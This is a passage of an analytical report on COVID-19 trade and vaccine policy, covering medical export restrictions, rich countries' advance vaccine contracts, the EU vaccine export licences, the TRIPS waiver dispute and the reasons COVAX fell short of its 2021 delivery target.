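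Some restrictions ended within weeks, but many were still in force in October. The German ban lasted about two weeks and the EU scheme ten. India restricted 26 products and lifted the curbs on most of them after five weeks. The share of world trade in medical goods covered by restrictions fell from 7.4% at the end of April to 4.3% at the end of September, so the most important exporters had eased their restrictions by then. Yet the number of medical restrictions in force fell only from 126 in May to 107 in October. Governments are often slow to remove such measures. An analysis by several WTO members found that, of 251 export restrictions on food that governments introduced between 2007 and 2012, when world food prices spiked, 88 outlasted the crisis.

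The export restrictions of spring 2020 fit the division claim fairly well. Governments that now believed in the danger put their own hospitals first, often without telling their trading partners. But Germany, the United States and India all softened their positions within weeks, after pressure from the European Commission, a company with factories abroad and the American president, respectively. Such pressure works only between parties that need something from each other, and poor importing countries had little to offer. Rich countries soon put themselves first with vaccines too, with more lasting effects.

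### Trade in the other direction

Governments also made it easier to import medical goods. From April 2020, these measures outnumbered export restrictions, and they covered more trade, $165 billion worth at 2019 values compared with $135 billion. Most were cuts in tariffs or other taxes. The United States, for example, suspended its trade-war tariffs on Chinese masks on 17 March, almost seven weeks after an industry association had asked it to.

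A country that cuts its tariff on masks mainly helps itself obtain more of them, even if the cut looks like cooperation. Evenett and colleagues found that, across 108 countries and territories, a 10% rise in the number of medical export restrictions went with about 5% more measures to ease imports. Governments that did both were trying to bring supplies in and keep them in. When every importer cuts its tariff during a shortage, much of the benefit may go to the sellers.

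A promise not to restrict exports is better evidence of cooperation, because the government that makes it may have to give something up. In April 2020 Singapore and New Zealand signed a declaration pledging to remove tariffs on a list of essential goods, including medicines and medical equipment, and not to block exports of those goods to each other. They invited other countries to join. Both are small economies that depend heavily on trade, so they had more to lose from closed borders than to gain from hoarding. Their pledge shows that restraint was possible during the panic, but it could do little to relieve the shortage because neither country supplied a large share of the world's masks. Some other countries, such as Chile, made it easier to import medical goods and, as far as Evenett and colleagues could find, did not restrict exports.

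Increased production, above all in China, relieved the shortage. On 6 March the Chinese government announced that daily output of ordinary masks had reached 100 million. Daily output of N95 masks had risen from 200,000 to 1.6 million, and daily output of protective clothing had risen from under 20,000 pieces early in the epidemic to 500,000. These are official figures, but export statistics also point to a large expansion. From April to December 2020 China exported 130% more masks and respirators by volume than in the same months of 2019. Its earnings from them rose tenfold over the whole year, from $5.4 billion to $53.8 billion, mostly because of higher prices. Chinese manufacturers had strong commercial reasons to sell, and Bown thinks their exports probably saved many lives.

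The supply of masks later recovered. By May 2021, an association of 26 small American mask makers, some of which had entered the business because of the shortage, was complaining to President Joe Biden that Chinese masks were too cheap.

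## Why did rich countries secure vaccines for themselves first?

Rich countries received vaccines first because they had signed contracts for them during 2020, before anyone knew which ones would work. On 14 December 2020, six days after the first vaccination outside a trial, high-income countries held contracts for 3.9 billion doses and low-income countries held none, according to the Duke Global Health Innovation Center's *Weekly COVID Vaccine Research Update* (2020). Critics call this vaccine nationalism, a government's policy of securing vaccines for its own population first, even if others need them more. It is easier to defend than the seizure of masks in Lyon because the buyers' money helped create the vaccines, but that defence doesn't cover everything they did in 2021.

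### Buying a place in the queue

An advance purchase agreement is a contract to buy doses of a vaccine before a regulator has approved it or a factory has made it. As *“No Regrets” Purchasing in a pandemic* (Thornton, Wilson and Gandhi, 2022) explains, the buyer promises to take a fixed number of doses from one company at an agreed price, and often pays part of it upfront. The deal usually depends on a condition, such as approval by a strict regulator. If the company meets that condition, the buyer must take the doses even if it no longer needs them.

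The contract moves risk from the seller to the buyer. In early 2020 a company faced the risk that the epidemic would fade before its vaccine was ready, as outbreaks of Ebola and Zika had faded after buyers signed similar contracts. With a guaranteed order, it could build a production line without waiting for trial results. By February 2021 the United States had promised Johnson & Johnson, Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech $11.92 billion for 700 million doses, or about $17 a dose. By comparison, the world market for influenza vaccine was worth $5–6 billion before the pandemic.

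The same contract also reduces the supply left for other countries. A factory can fill only so many vials a month, and if the company has promised them all, a country that orders later has to wait, even if it can pay as much. Governments had seen this happen in the swine flu pandemic of 2009. Sixteen EU countries had advance agreements before it began, and the first manufacturers delivered about three months after the WHO declared an emergency. For at least the first year, these agreements left too little capacity for the WHO and countries without contracts.

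Rich governments also signed with several companies at once, since most vaccine candidates fail. Suppose there are six candidates, each with an independent 30% chance of success. A government that orders from only one has a 70% chance of getting no vaccine. If it orders enough for everyone from all six, that chance falls to 0.7⁶, or about 12%. But if five of the six succeed, it has five times as much vaccine as it needs.

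By mid-August 2020, the United States had secured 800 million doses of at least six vaccines and the United Kingdom 340 million, according to *COVID-19 vaccine inequity in African low-income countries*. *More Pain, More Gain!* reports that the two governments eventually signed nine agreements each, Canada eight and the European Union seven. Far more vaccine candidates succeeded than the buyers had expected, so a government that ended up with five doses per person had not necessarily set out to hoard. But its contracts still kept other countries waiting, and they gave every other government a reason to sign quickly, much as one export ban had led to the next.

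COVAX, the scheme led by Gavi, CEPI and the WHO to buy vaccines jointly and share them among countries, also used advance purchase agreements, but rich governments had more money and could commit it sooner.

### Doses per person

Duke's researchers published running totals of confirmed vaccine purchases. The table shows two of these totals divided by the 2020 populations in *Pharmaceutical Industry's Engagement in the Global Equitable Distribution of COVID-19 Vaccines*. One total is from the Duke Global Health Innovation Center's *Weekly COVID Vaccine Research Update* (2021), and the other is from Taylor (2021), in the update of 23 April. Most of the vaccines required two doses.

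| Income group | Population (billions) | Doses bought per person, 19 January 2021 | Doses bought per person, 23 April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.25 | 3.36 | 3.76 |
| Upper-middle | 2.51 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Lower-middle | 3.33 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Low | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.16 |
| Low and lower-middle together | 4.00 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The low-income row overstates what low-income countries had bought, because it consists largely of a joint purchase by the African Union, which was also buying for its middle-income members. The combined row for the two poorest groups is more reliable. It shows that high-income countries had bought about twenty times as many doses per person as those groups in January, and ten times as many in April. COVAX had another 1.07 billion doses on order in January. Even if all of these had gone to the two poorest groups, they would have had only 0.44 doses per person.

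Deliveries were at first even more unequal than contracts. Of the first 700 million doses given, richer countries received more than 87% and low-income countries 0.2%. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) reports that 69% of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated by 8 December 2021, compared with 30% in lower-middle-income countries and under 4% in low-income ones.

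By late October 2021, a global shortage could hardly explain why poor countries lacked vaccine. In *The glut of COVID-19 vaccines is a myth* (2021), the health organisation Resolve to Save Lives counted 7.8 billion doses delivered, enough to give two doses to about half of humanity, and so to everyone at high risk. The organisation still called supply the main barrier, while Duke Global Health Innovation Center's *Speedometer Blog* blamed distribution, since factories were making about 1.5 billion doses a month. Both were right, because there was enough vaccine in the world but health ministries in poor countries did not have enough.

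*Which roads lead to access?* found that Moderna had committed about 80% of its doses to high-income countries, Pfizer-BioNTech 67%, and AstraZeneca only 19%. More than half of AstraZeneca's doses went to lower-middle-income countries, mostly India. Where a poor country did get vaccines early, the choice of seller may have mattered as much as any government's generosity.

### Two buyers and one manufacturer

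Even among rich countries, contracts did not always settle who got doses first. In January 2021 AstraZeneca told the EU that it would deliver far fewer doses in the coming months than planned. The company blamed low yields at a European plant and said it had promised only to make its best efforts to deliver. The European Commission, which had bought the doses for all the member states, disagreed. It had also seen Britain, another AstraZeneca customer, begin vaccinating before the EU did.

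On 29 January the Commission introduced a licence requirement for exports of COVID-19 vaccine. World Services Group (2021), a network of law firms, links the measure directly to the AstraZeneca dispute. The Commission did not name the company in the preamble to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/111* (2021), but it complained that certain manufacturers would miss their targets "in potential breach of their contractual commitments". It also worried that vaccine made in the EU might go to "non-vulnerable countries".

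A company that wanted to export had to apply to the member state where it made the vaccine. Officials there could approve the shipment only if it was too small to threaten deliveries under the EU's own contracts. They had two working days to draft a decision, and if the Commission objected, its opinion was binding. The company also had to disclose where it had sent its vaccine over the previous three months, which would show the Commission whether doses had gone to other customers while the EU waited.

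The European Commission exempted 92 low- and middle-income countries from its vaccine export controls, along with all COVAX deliveries, humanitarian shipments and many neighbours, including Switzerland, Norway, Ukraine and Israel. Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia were not exempt. The controls protected poor countries' access to supplies much better than the EU's licensing of mask exports had in 2020. The EU used them mainly in its dispute with other rich buyers.

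EU member states approved nearly all requests to export vaccines. The best-known refusal came in March 2021, when Italy stopped about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia. Later that month the Commission tightened the rules, citing continuing delays and a lack of transparency. Officials now had to consider whether the destination restricted its own exports and how well supplied it already was, as well as the size of the shipment. The Commission had expected the scheme to last until 31 March 2021, but it ran through 31 December (Agence Europe, 2021).

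The United States and Britain had no vaccine export licensing scheme like the EU's, yet few doses left either country in the first months of 2021. Their contracts gave them first claim on doses from domestic factories, so they didn't need to restrict exports. By June, 49% of people in Britain and 46% in the United States had received vaccine, compared with about 34% in the EU. The EU was criticised more for its published export rule, which still let most vaccine leave, than the United States and Britain were for contracts that kept vaccine at home. Counting export restrictions, as trade economists did for masks, would therefore be a poor way to measure who shared vaccine.

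The EU was more cooperative among its own members. The Commission signed contracts with eight manufacturers for all participating states, so small countries did not have to bid against Germany. By mid-July 2021 the EU had enough vaccine for 70% of its population, although only five of the eight products had reached the market by mid-2022. Thornton and colleagues count this as a success for pooled buying, but point out that a pool can make things worse for those outside it.

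### What would sharing have cost?

A made-up example helps distinguish the world's interest from that of the country that owns the vaccine. Countries A and B each have 20 million people at high risk from the disease. A has 40 million courses of vaccine and B has none. Half of all people will catch the virus. It kills 2% of infected people at high risk and 0.05% of those at low risk, and vaccination prevents 90% of deaths.

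If A keeps everything, it vaccinates its 20 million high-risk people and 20 million others. The number of deaths averted is

20 million × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.9 = 180,000 among those at high risk, plus

20 million × 0.5 × 0.0005 × 0.9 = 4,500 among those at low risk,

or 184,500 in all. If A gives half its courses to B's high-risk people, it averts 180,000 deaths in each country, or 360,000. The same vaccine saves almost twice as many lives. But A itself loses 4,500 people whom it could have saved.

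Sharing is therefore better for the world and worse for A, unless uncontrolled infection in B could also harm A, for example by producing a new variant or disrupting A's trade. Suppose a new variant would kill 100,000 people in A. Sharing would then serve A's own interest if it cut the chance of that variant by more than 4.5 percentage points. Nobody could measure such a probability in early 2021, so a finance minister who wanted to keep the doses and a health activist who wanted to send them abroad could both claim to be prudent.

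The example leaves out a lot. Vaccination reduced transmission somewhat, at least before Omicron, so vaccinating a young adult in A would also protect A's old people. B might lack the nurses and refrigerators to use 20 million courses in time. But the example assumes that A gives up nothing until all its high-risk people are safe, which is about what a fair-minded but patriotic government could have promised its voters.

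### Estimates of the deaths

Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London studied the first year of vaccination in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. For each country, they fitted a model of transmission to estimates of excess deaths, then ran it again without vaccines. They concluded that vaccination had averted 19.8 million deaths by 8 December 2021, or 14.4 million when they used only officially reported COVID-19 deaths. About 8 million of the 19.8 million were in high-income countries and only 180,000 in low-income ones.

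They also estimated how many more deaths would have been averted if every country had met the international vaccination targets for the end of 2021. COVAX aimed to fully vaccinate 20% of people in the poorer countries it supplied, which would have averted another 156,900 deaths. The WHO's target of 40% in every country would have averted another 599,300 deaths compared with what actually happened. In low-income countries, meeting the WHO target would have more than doubled the number of lives that vaccines saved.

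The researchers modelled giving the lagging countries extra vaccine without taking any from the others, so these figures are not the death toll of hoarding, though people often cite them that way. The researchers also multiplied each country's actual roll-out by a constant, so a country that began late still began late in the model. That tends to make the figures too low as an estimate of how many deaths early sharing could have prevented.

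*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) used a model of 152 countries that kept the total vaccine supply in 2021 fixed and changed only who received it. Full sharing from the start of the year, with doses allocated by how many people each country still had to vaccinate, would have reduced deaths worldwide by 1.3 million, or about 13%, by the end of 2021. Deaths would have fallen by 39% in low-income countries and 25% in lower-middle-income ones.

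In high-income countries, deaths would have risen by 22%. If vaccines had also been allocated by age, with more going to countries with more old people, deaths would have risen by 16% in high-income countries and fallen by 30% in low-income ones. This is a larger sacrifice than country A makes in the example, partly because full sharing would have made some pensioners in rich countries wait. Moore and colleagues nonetheless write that sharing by need would have "beneficial effects for all". Their results support that only if rich countries had also lifted restrictions on daily life more slowly. In that case, the worldwide death rate by the end of 2021 would have been 84 per 100,000 instead of 133, but people in rich countries would have had more months of closed restaurants and cancelled weddings.

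Much of that larger benefit depends on how the model handles variants. In the model, the appearance of more contagious variants depends on total infections worldwide, and Delta does not arise while fewer than about 35% of people have caught the virus. But the earliest known samples of Delta were collected in India in October 2020, before any country had begun mass vaccination. Sharing vaccines in 2021 could not have prevented Delta, although it might have slowed its spread. The estimate of 1.3 million also assumes that poor countries could have delivered the doses and that most people would have accepted them.

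Sharing vaccines did the most good when rich countries started at the beginning, or as soon as they had vaccinated everyone over 65. Waiting until everyone over 40 was vaccinated lost most of the benefit, because by then the virus had already spread widely in many poorer countries. A government could have vaccinated its own pensioners first and still achieved much of the benefit, as long as it then sent vaccine abroad before vaccinating healthy thirty-year-olds. Most rich countries went on to vaccinate all adults, then children, and then to give boosters.

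### The economic argument

Appeals to self-interest may persuade finance ministries more than appeals to solidarity. *Estimates of the Global Burden of COVID-19* summarises the most extensive economic model of delayed vaccination, which put the worldwide loss at $3.8 trillion over one year if less advanced economies vaccinated only half their people instead of all of them. About 49% of that loss, $1.86 trillion, would fall on advanced economies, even though the model assumes that they are fully vaccinated and have fully recovered at home. They would lose because their trading partners had not recovered. A German carmaker, for instance, cannot sell to customers under lockdown or finish cars without imported parts.

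Data support the existence of a link between vaccination in one country and economic activity in its trading partners, but do not confirm the size of that link. *The effects of COVID-19 vaccines on economic activity* examined 43 countries between December 2020 and June 2021, using nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from traffic and industry, as a daily sign of economic activity. About 20 days after American vaccinations increased, activity rose in countries that traded heavily with the United States. However, this is the effect of a rich country's vaccinations on its partners, and a small poor country would have less influence on American factories.

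The $3.8 trillion figure is also easy to misuse. The model assumes that advanced economies are fully vaccinated in every scenario, so they never have to choose between their own people and foreigners. It compares a world with enough vaccine to a world with too little. That comparison is a strong argument for funding more production, because even a small part of $1.86 trillion would have bought many factories. It is much less useful for deciding whether a government should have given away a dose in February 2021, when no amount of money could have produced another one by March.

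### Did national money create the supply?

Defenders of the rich countries argue that their self-interested spending increased the total supply of vaccines. Their main example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme launched in May 2020 to pay for vaccine development and for manufacturing before the trials had ended. *A Global Study on the Correlates of Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, which is otherwise about the harm done by unequal distribution, partly credits such early investment for the vaccines. Thornton and colleagues also acknowledge that some products might not exist at all without advance purchase agreements.

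Earlier vaccination saved many lives. If vaccines averted 19.8 million deaths in a year, they averted an average of 1.65 million a month. By this crude arithmetic, if national funding brought the whole roll-out forward by one month, it saved more people than the 1.3 million Moore and colleagues think full sharing would have saved. But the number of deaths averted varied widely from month to month, and nobody knows how much time the funding gained, partly because companies also ran trial phases in parallel and regulators worked faster than usual. Critics of the contracts still need to explain where else the money would have come from in the summer of 2020.

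Paying for a vaccine and keeping it are separate decisions. Congress might have refused to spend billions on vaccines that went straight into a world pool, but it seems much less likely to have refused if the contracts had promised to release doses once every American over 65 had been offered one. By June 2021, most of the scientific risk had passed and buyers had 16 billion doses on order, far more than the world was likely to use. Yet they signed 43 more agreements, for another 4 billion doses, over roughly the next year. Those later contracts can hardly have been needed to get companies to develop vaccines, because the vaccines already existed.

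Moore and colleagues also suggest that hoarding may have limited production. The countries that made and financed the vaccines already had plenty of doses, so they had little reason to pay for many more. If they had shared from the start, they would have faced the shortage too and had more reason to fund extra production.

### The fight over patents

Poor countries also proposed increasing supply by letting more companies make the vaccines. They saw TRIPS, the WTO agreement that requires members to protect intellectual property, as the obstacle. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend much of it for anything used to prevent, contain or treat COVID-19. Their proposal covered patents, copyright, industrial designs and trade secrets, and applied to tests and drugs as well as vaccines. According to *From necessity to flexibility*, developed countries with 13% of the world's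 population had by then bought 51% of the vaccine on order.

More than 100 WTO members supported the TRIPS waiver and 65 sponsored it. They argued that intellectual property was an obstacle to expanding manufacturing, according to South Centre's *TRIPS Waiver* (2022). A factory owner in Dhaka or Cape Town who might be able to make a vaccine would not invest if a lawsuit could shut the plant down. Developing countries also could not count on companies to share their technology voluntarily. Pfizer and Moderna declined to do so, even though the WHO offered to help set up a production hub.

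Opponents of the waiver, mostly rich countries, called it unnecessary and counterproductive, according to Think Global Health. TRIPS already let a government authorise production without the patent holder's consent, and in an emergency the government did not have to negotiate first. Mondaq's *Breaking news from the WTO* reports that the drug industry preferred voluntary licences and patent pools. Companies also warned that they would invest less in the next pandemic if governments took away their rights in this one.

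The opponents' best argument was that a patent does not describe everything a manufacturer needs to know, such as how to keep a delicate process stable from one batch to the next. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, and a year later no other company was selling a copy of its vaccine. The original proposal also covered trade secrets, but suspending their protection does not oblige anyone to reveal them. Supporters could answer that this was a reason to also require companies to teach others. Merck showed that licensing could work when a company was willing, by letting other manufacturers supply its antiviral drug molnupiravir to 105 countries.

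In May 2021 the Biden administration said it supported a waiver in principle, but only for vaccines. The EU remained opposed. From December the United States, the EU, India and South Africa negotiated in private, and WTO ministers adopted a compromise on 17 June 2022, twenty months after the original request. Rutschman (2022) observes in *Ministerial Decision on the Trips Agreement (WTO)* that the compromise was based largely on an EU text.

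Under the WTO's June 2022 decision, a developing country can authorise a company to make COVID-19 vaccines without the patent holder's consent and export any share of them to other developing countries. Normally, most goods made under such an authorisation must supply the domestic market. The permission lasts five years, and the patent holder still receives payment. Most of the decision's other provisions only clarify what TRIPS already allowed. Ministers left out trade secrets and know-how, postponed deciding whether to cover tests and treatments, and encouraged developing countries that could already make COVID-19 vaccines to promise not to use the decision. Knowledge Ecology International's *The June 17, 2022 WTO Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022) calls the decision a narrow and temporary exception to an export restriction.

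By June 2022 the world had more vaccine than it could use, so even a generous waiver would have come too late. A broad waiver in October 2020 would probably not have produced many extra doses in the first half of 2021 either, because plants take a long time to build and certify. It might have helped by 2022, or with simpler products such as drugs. The dispute is still evidence about cooperation, because rich countries' governments resisted the waiver to protect their companies and future research, even though it would not have taken any doses from their citizens.

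### How far may a government favour its own citizens?

Almost nobody thinks that a government must treat foreigners exactly like its own people. The duty to taxpayers that justified keeping some masks at home applies to vaccines too. An elected leader who let pensioners die at home to save slightly more people abroad would soon lose office and be unable to share anything else. Opponents of this view, often called cosmopolitans, reply that people's lives matter equally wherever they were born. They would send each dose to the person it would help most, wherever that person lives.

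In the two-country example, if A shares its vaccines, 4,500 more of its own people die but 180,000 of B's are saved, or 40 foreigners for each citizen. A government should therefore share if it gives a foreign life more than one-fortieth of the weight of a citizen's. It could take a position between these two, valuing its own people ten or twenty times as highly as others, and still have no excuse for vaccinating healthy young adults while old people elsewhere had no vaccine. That much partiality would justify a lot of what rich countries did in January 2021, but much less of what they did in July.

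Some ethicists proposed a limit during the pandemic that does not rely on such weights. On their view, a government may keep vaccine until deaths at home fall to about the level of a bad flu season, which societies tolerate without emergency measures, and must then share. This rule is easy to explain to the public. However, a country that handles the epidemic badly may keep more vaccine than one that handles it well, unless the rule also requires reasonable efforts to control the disease.

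Thornton and colleagues, some of whom work for UNICEF's purchasing division, ask whether fairness requires that those who paid in advance receive vaccine at the same time as those who did not, and if not, how much sooner those who paid may receive it. A country that financed a factory has a better claim to its early output than one that merely outbid others for it. But that claim rests on the risk the country took, and it weakens once the country has enough vaccine to protect the people for whom it took that risk. Many rich countries bought more than five doses per inhabitant, and some bought more than ten. In the United States, pharmacies and other vaccination sites threw away at least 15 million doses in the spring and summer of 2021.

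## Why did COVAX miss its target?

COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses of vaccine by the end of 2021 and delivered 957 million. It fell short mainly because it could not get enough vaccine for most of the year. Rich countries had already contracted for much of the early supply, and then India, where COVAX had placed its biggest order, stopped exporting. A shortage of cash in 2020, which Gavi has often blamed, probably mattered less than either.

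### How the scheme was meant to work

Gavi, a partnership that buys vaccines for poor countries, handled COVAX's purchases. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, invested in promising candidates, and the WHO set the rules for sharing. They wanted to avoid what happened in the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when poor countries had to wait for rich countries' leftover vaccines. They planned for rich and poor countries to pool their orders, buy from many manufacturers and share the doses in proportion to population.

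Self-financing countries would pay for their own doses, while donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries and territories. Every member would receive vaccine at the same rate until it had enough for 20% of its people, roughly its health workers, older people and those with serious illnesses. No member could receive more until all had reached 20%.

COVAX offered rich countries a form of insurance through a share in its wide portfolio of vaccine candidates. This share was valuable to a government with a contract for only one candidate, but it added little for a government that had already ordered from six or seven companies and was unlikely to end up with nothing. The insurance therefore appealed least to the governments with the most money, whose orders would have given COVAX the most bargaining power.

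By the time Gavi finalised COVAX's design, the United States, the EU, China and Russia had all indicated that they would not buy vaccines through the scheme, according to an independent evaluation that Gavi's board commissioned, *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023). China did join in October 2020, and the United States followed in January 2021, after Joe Biden became president. The EU helped to fund COVAX but bought vaccines for its own members separately, and Russia stayed out.

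Britain joined as a self-financing country and pressed for better terms on behalf of several rich governments. Gavi agreed to let self-financing countries turn down particular vaccines if they paid more of the price upfront. It also let them order enough doses for up to half their people. Gavi at first offered subsidised countries enough for a fifth of their people, and they took the vaccines it chose. These concessions to the self-financing countries kept some important donors in the scheme. Their money also arrived first, so it paid for most of COVAX's first order from Pfizer.

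### Forecasts and deliveries

COVAX's forecasts counted "available" doses, meaning those that manufacturers were expected to release to COVAX. A dose might leave the factory weeks before it reached a country, and even longer before a nurse gave it to someone.

In January, COVAX (2021) expected 2.27 billion doses to be available by December. COVAX was still negotiating deals for 630 million of these doses, and it counted each dose of a single-shot vaccine as two. Two days later, WHO's *COVAX Announces new agreement, plans for first deliveries* (2021) said the scheme was "on track" to deliver at least 2 billion doses that year.

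The forecasts then fell. In June, Nguyen (2021), the scheme's managing director, gave a figure of 1.9 billion doses in *What does COVAX's latest supply forecast tell us?* and called it encouraging, given the disruption to supplies. Gavi (2021) lowered the forecast to 1.425 billion in September, then to about 1.3 billion in a paper for its board late in the year.

| Date | Doses expected by the end of 2021 | Doses delivered so far |
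|---|---|---|
| 2020 (original target) | 2 billion delivered | None |
| January 2021 | 2.27 billion available | Almost none |
| June 2021 | 1.9 billion available | Over 70 million (late May) |
| September 2021 | 1.425 billion available | 240 million |
| November 2021 | About 1.3 billion available | Over 500 million |
| End of 2021 | | 957 million |

The May figure comes from CEPI's *COVAX Joint Statement* (2021) and the November one from Medical Xpress' *Covax hits 500 mn COVID-19 vaccine dose deliveries* (2021). COVAX had delivered only 230 million doses by the end of August, according to Jerving's *COVAX reduces end-of-year forecast figures* (2021). It had delivered fewer than that by mid-year, when 640 million were supposed to be available under the January forecast. Nearly half of the year's deliveries came in the last six weeks.

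The total shortfall is partly misleading because most of the missing doses were meant for countries that were paying for their own. COVAX planned to deliver 950 million doses to these self-financing countries, many of which had bought vaccine elsewhere, and delivered about 110 million. It also planned to deliver 950 million to subsidised countries and delivered 833 million. That was close to the plan, but in January 2021 COVAX had promised them at least 1.3 billion.

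The delay harmed poor countries more than the final total suggests. Low-income countries got 79% of their vaccine in 2021 from COVAX, so they had few other suppliers when its deliveries were late. Uganda expected 3.5 million doses by June and received 864,000, according to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. Infections there rose by 39% between May and June.

Delivered doses also took time to reach people. By the end of 2021, COVAX had supplied low-income countries with enough vaccine to give 22% of their people a first dose, but only 9% had received one from any source.

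COVAX had delivered nearly 2 billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023, so it took about three years to deliver what it had planned to deliver in one. It could have delivered more. By early 2022 it had access to as many as 4 billion doses, but demand was shrinking fast, and it was trying to get out of some of its orders.

### Would more money have helped?

Gavi's rules required it to have the money to cover every binding order. By December 2020 donors had pledged $2.4 billion for the subsidised countries, but only $400 million had arrived, mainly because governments needed time to get parliamentary or other approval. Gavi's audit committee at first would not let it use its core funds to fill the gap. COVAX therefore ended the year with binding contracts for only 370 million doses, from AstraZeneca and the Serum Institute of India. The United States alone had secured more than twice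 as many by August.

Cooper and colleagues are not sure that COVAX lost its place in line because its money came too late. Some senior insiders told them that a lack of cash had never held up a finished deal, though others disagreed. COVAX had substantial funds by early 2021, yet it did not sign with Moderna or Johnson & Johnson until May. Pfizer agreed in January to supply just 40 million doses. Some people said Pfizer had offered no more, while others said COVAX worried about how poor countries would store a vaccine that had to be kept extremely cold.

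If companies served the best-paying customers first, more money could perhaps have helped COVAX get doses earlier by letting it offer higher prices. It paid up to about $6.75 for a Pfizer dose, while high-income countries paid $20.85 on average. But 500 million doses at that higher price would have cost $10.4 billion, slightly more than donors had pledged for the subsidised countries by the end of 2021, and rich governments could also have raised their own offers. By 2021, extra money would mostly have changed who got the doses. In the spring of 2020, when companies were still deciding how many production lines to build, it might have increased the total supply.

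### India's export halt

The Serum Institute of India is the world's largest vaccine manufacturer and had been Gavi's most important supplier for years. In 2020 it agreed to make AstraZeneca's vaccine for COVAX at $3 a dose. With help from the Gates Foundation, Gavi paid it $300 million in advance, half the price of 200 million doses. The institute was to use the money to expand production for poor countries.

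COVAX depended heavily on one company, the Serum Institute. The distribution plan that COVAX (2021) published in February listed 240 million doses from the institute and 96 million from AstraZeneca itself. The institute was to provide 64% of all doses in the first three rounds of allocation, which covered supplies until the end of May.

India halted vaccine exports in March 2021 as a deadly second wave of infections began. By late May, CEPI and its partners expected the surge in India to leave COVAX 190 million doses short at the end of June. Those missing doses explain only part of the shortfall in the first half of the year. Even with them, COVAX would have delivered fewer than 420 million doses by the end of June.

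The extra capacity did save lives, mostly in India. By October the Serum Institute had supplied about 867 million doses to India's vaccination programme, whereas COVAX had allotted India about 180 million. India had a better excuse for keeping vaccine than most rich countries did, because it was a lower-middle-income country in its worst wave and many of its old people were still unprotected. That excuse weakened as the wave passed, yet little of the institute's vaccine reached COVAX's other members until late in the year.

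COVAX could have foreseen the danger. India had restricted exports of medicines in March 2020, and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, had run into similar trouble when it tried to buy protective equipment there. Cooper and colleagues still consider the order reasonable, because no other supplier was clearly both able and willing to provide as much vaccine in the first half of 2021. That is a fair defence of the order, but a less convincing one of Gavi's investment in production capacity, since the Serum Institute was the only manufacturer whose expansion Gavi funded directly.

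### At the back of the queue

COVAX's other suppliers were late too. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca had trouble increasing production, and regulators had not yet approved two other vaccines that COVAX had ordered. Health Policy Watch's *Battling 'supply constraints', COVAX May Only Deliver 20% Of Vaccine Target* (2021) reported in April that manufacturers were also running short of the filters and bags they needed to make vaccines.

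COVAX suspected that some companies were serving other customers first. Nguyen complained in September that manufacturers too often deferred COVAX's supplies, and that nobody could tell whether other buyers were being served ahead of it. Many of the evaluators' interviewees shared this suspicion, but no company admitted it and the evaluators found no decisive proof. COVAX had few ways to prevent such treatment in any case, because most of its contracts contained no enforceable delivery dates.

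Gavi could have put more public pressure on companies and rich governments. It mostly held back until late 2021, partly because it had signed strict confidentiality agreements and partly because it depended on those companies and governments for vaccines and money. Its senior staff also doubted that criticism would have much effect on governments whose voters wanted vaccines. Cooper and colleagues call Gavi's silence a missed opportunity. Public criticism might well have worked on companies that cared about their reputations, but it seems less likely to have persuaded a president to send vaccines abroad in February 2021.

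### Donated doses

COVAX's designers had left donations out of their plans because they wanted poor countries to have their own orders. After India halted vaccine exports, COVAX badly needed donations. Rich countries had ordered far more vaccine than they could use, but by September they had given less than 15% of the 1 billion doses they had promised.

Donations were slow partly because each one required an agreement between Gavi, the donor and the manufacturer, and COVAX had done little to prepare for donations. Donors sometimes also specified which countries should get their vaccine. Some doses were close to expiring, so health ministries had to use them quickly or refuse them. Seth Berkley, Gavi's chief executive, complained that he could not plan deliveries with countries because he did not know how many donated doses would arrive or when.

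Donations nevertheless made up about half of what COVAX delivered in 2021. The largest source was a deal between the United States and Pfizer, announced in June and doubled in September, for an initial 500 million doses made specifically for COVAX. The American government bought and donated some of these doses, while COVAX paid for others. They were much easier to use than another country's surplus doses because they came straight from the factory on a more predictable schedule.

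COVAX also asked countries with high vaccination rates to give up their places in the manufacturers' queues so that it could get fresh doses sooner. Those countries would receive their own doses later, which was a much smaller sacrifice than giving them up. By September 2021, 80% of people in high- and upper-middle-income countries had received a first dose, compared with 20% in poorer countries. Many governments could therefore have managed the delay.

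### Lawsuits, freezers and nurses

Vaccine companies wanted protection from lawsuits if their products injured people. COVAX therefore required subsidised countries to take on the liability, which sometimes meant passing new laws. It also set up a fund to compensate people who suffered serious harm. Few people had received payments by the end of 2021, and the fund was expensive to run. The evaluators heard sharply different opinions about whether these arrangements had prevented worse delays or caused unnecessary ones.

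The liability problem was clearly serious for refugees and others whom governments might not vaccinate. COVAX had set aside up to 5% of its doses for them, which aid agencies could deliver. But the agencies could not promise to cover the vaccine companies' legal costs, and many companies were slow to waive that requirement. There was also too little money for delivery. By the end of 2021, the reserve had shipped 3.2 million of a planned 50 million doses.

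Many health services were not ready for large deliveries either. Gavi had assumed that others, above all the World Bank, would pay most of the cost of getting vaccine from airports to clinics. It provided $150 million in September 2020 for refrigerators and expert help, then approved another $775 million in June 2021, when it was clear that money from the others was not coming fast enough. Little of the $775 million had reached countries by the end of 2021. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, vaccine had to travel so far, often on bad roads, that officials could hardly move unused doses to another province before they expired.

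These problems help explain why people in low-income countries had received fewer than half of the first doses that COVAX's supplies could have provided. They do not explain why the supplies were late, and the delay caused some of the problems. In Senegal, COVAX's vaccine arrived after demand had fallen. Officials there also faced false rumours about AstraZeneca's vaccine and suspicion of foreign programmes. Earlier delivery would not have removed those obstacles, but the vaccine would have arrived while more people still wanted it.

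### The argument over COVAX's design

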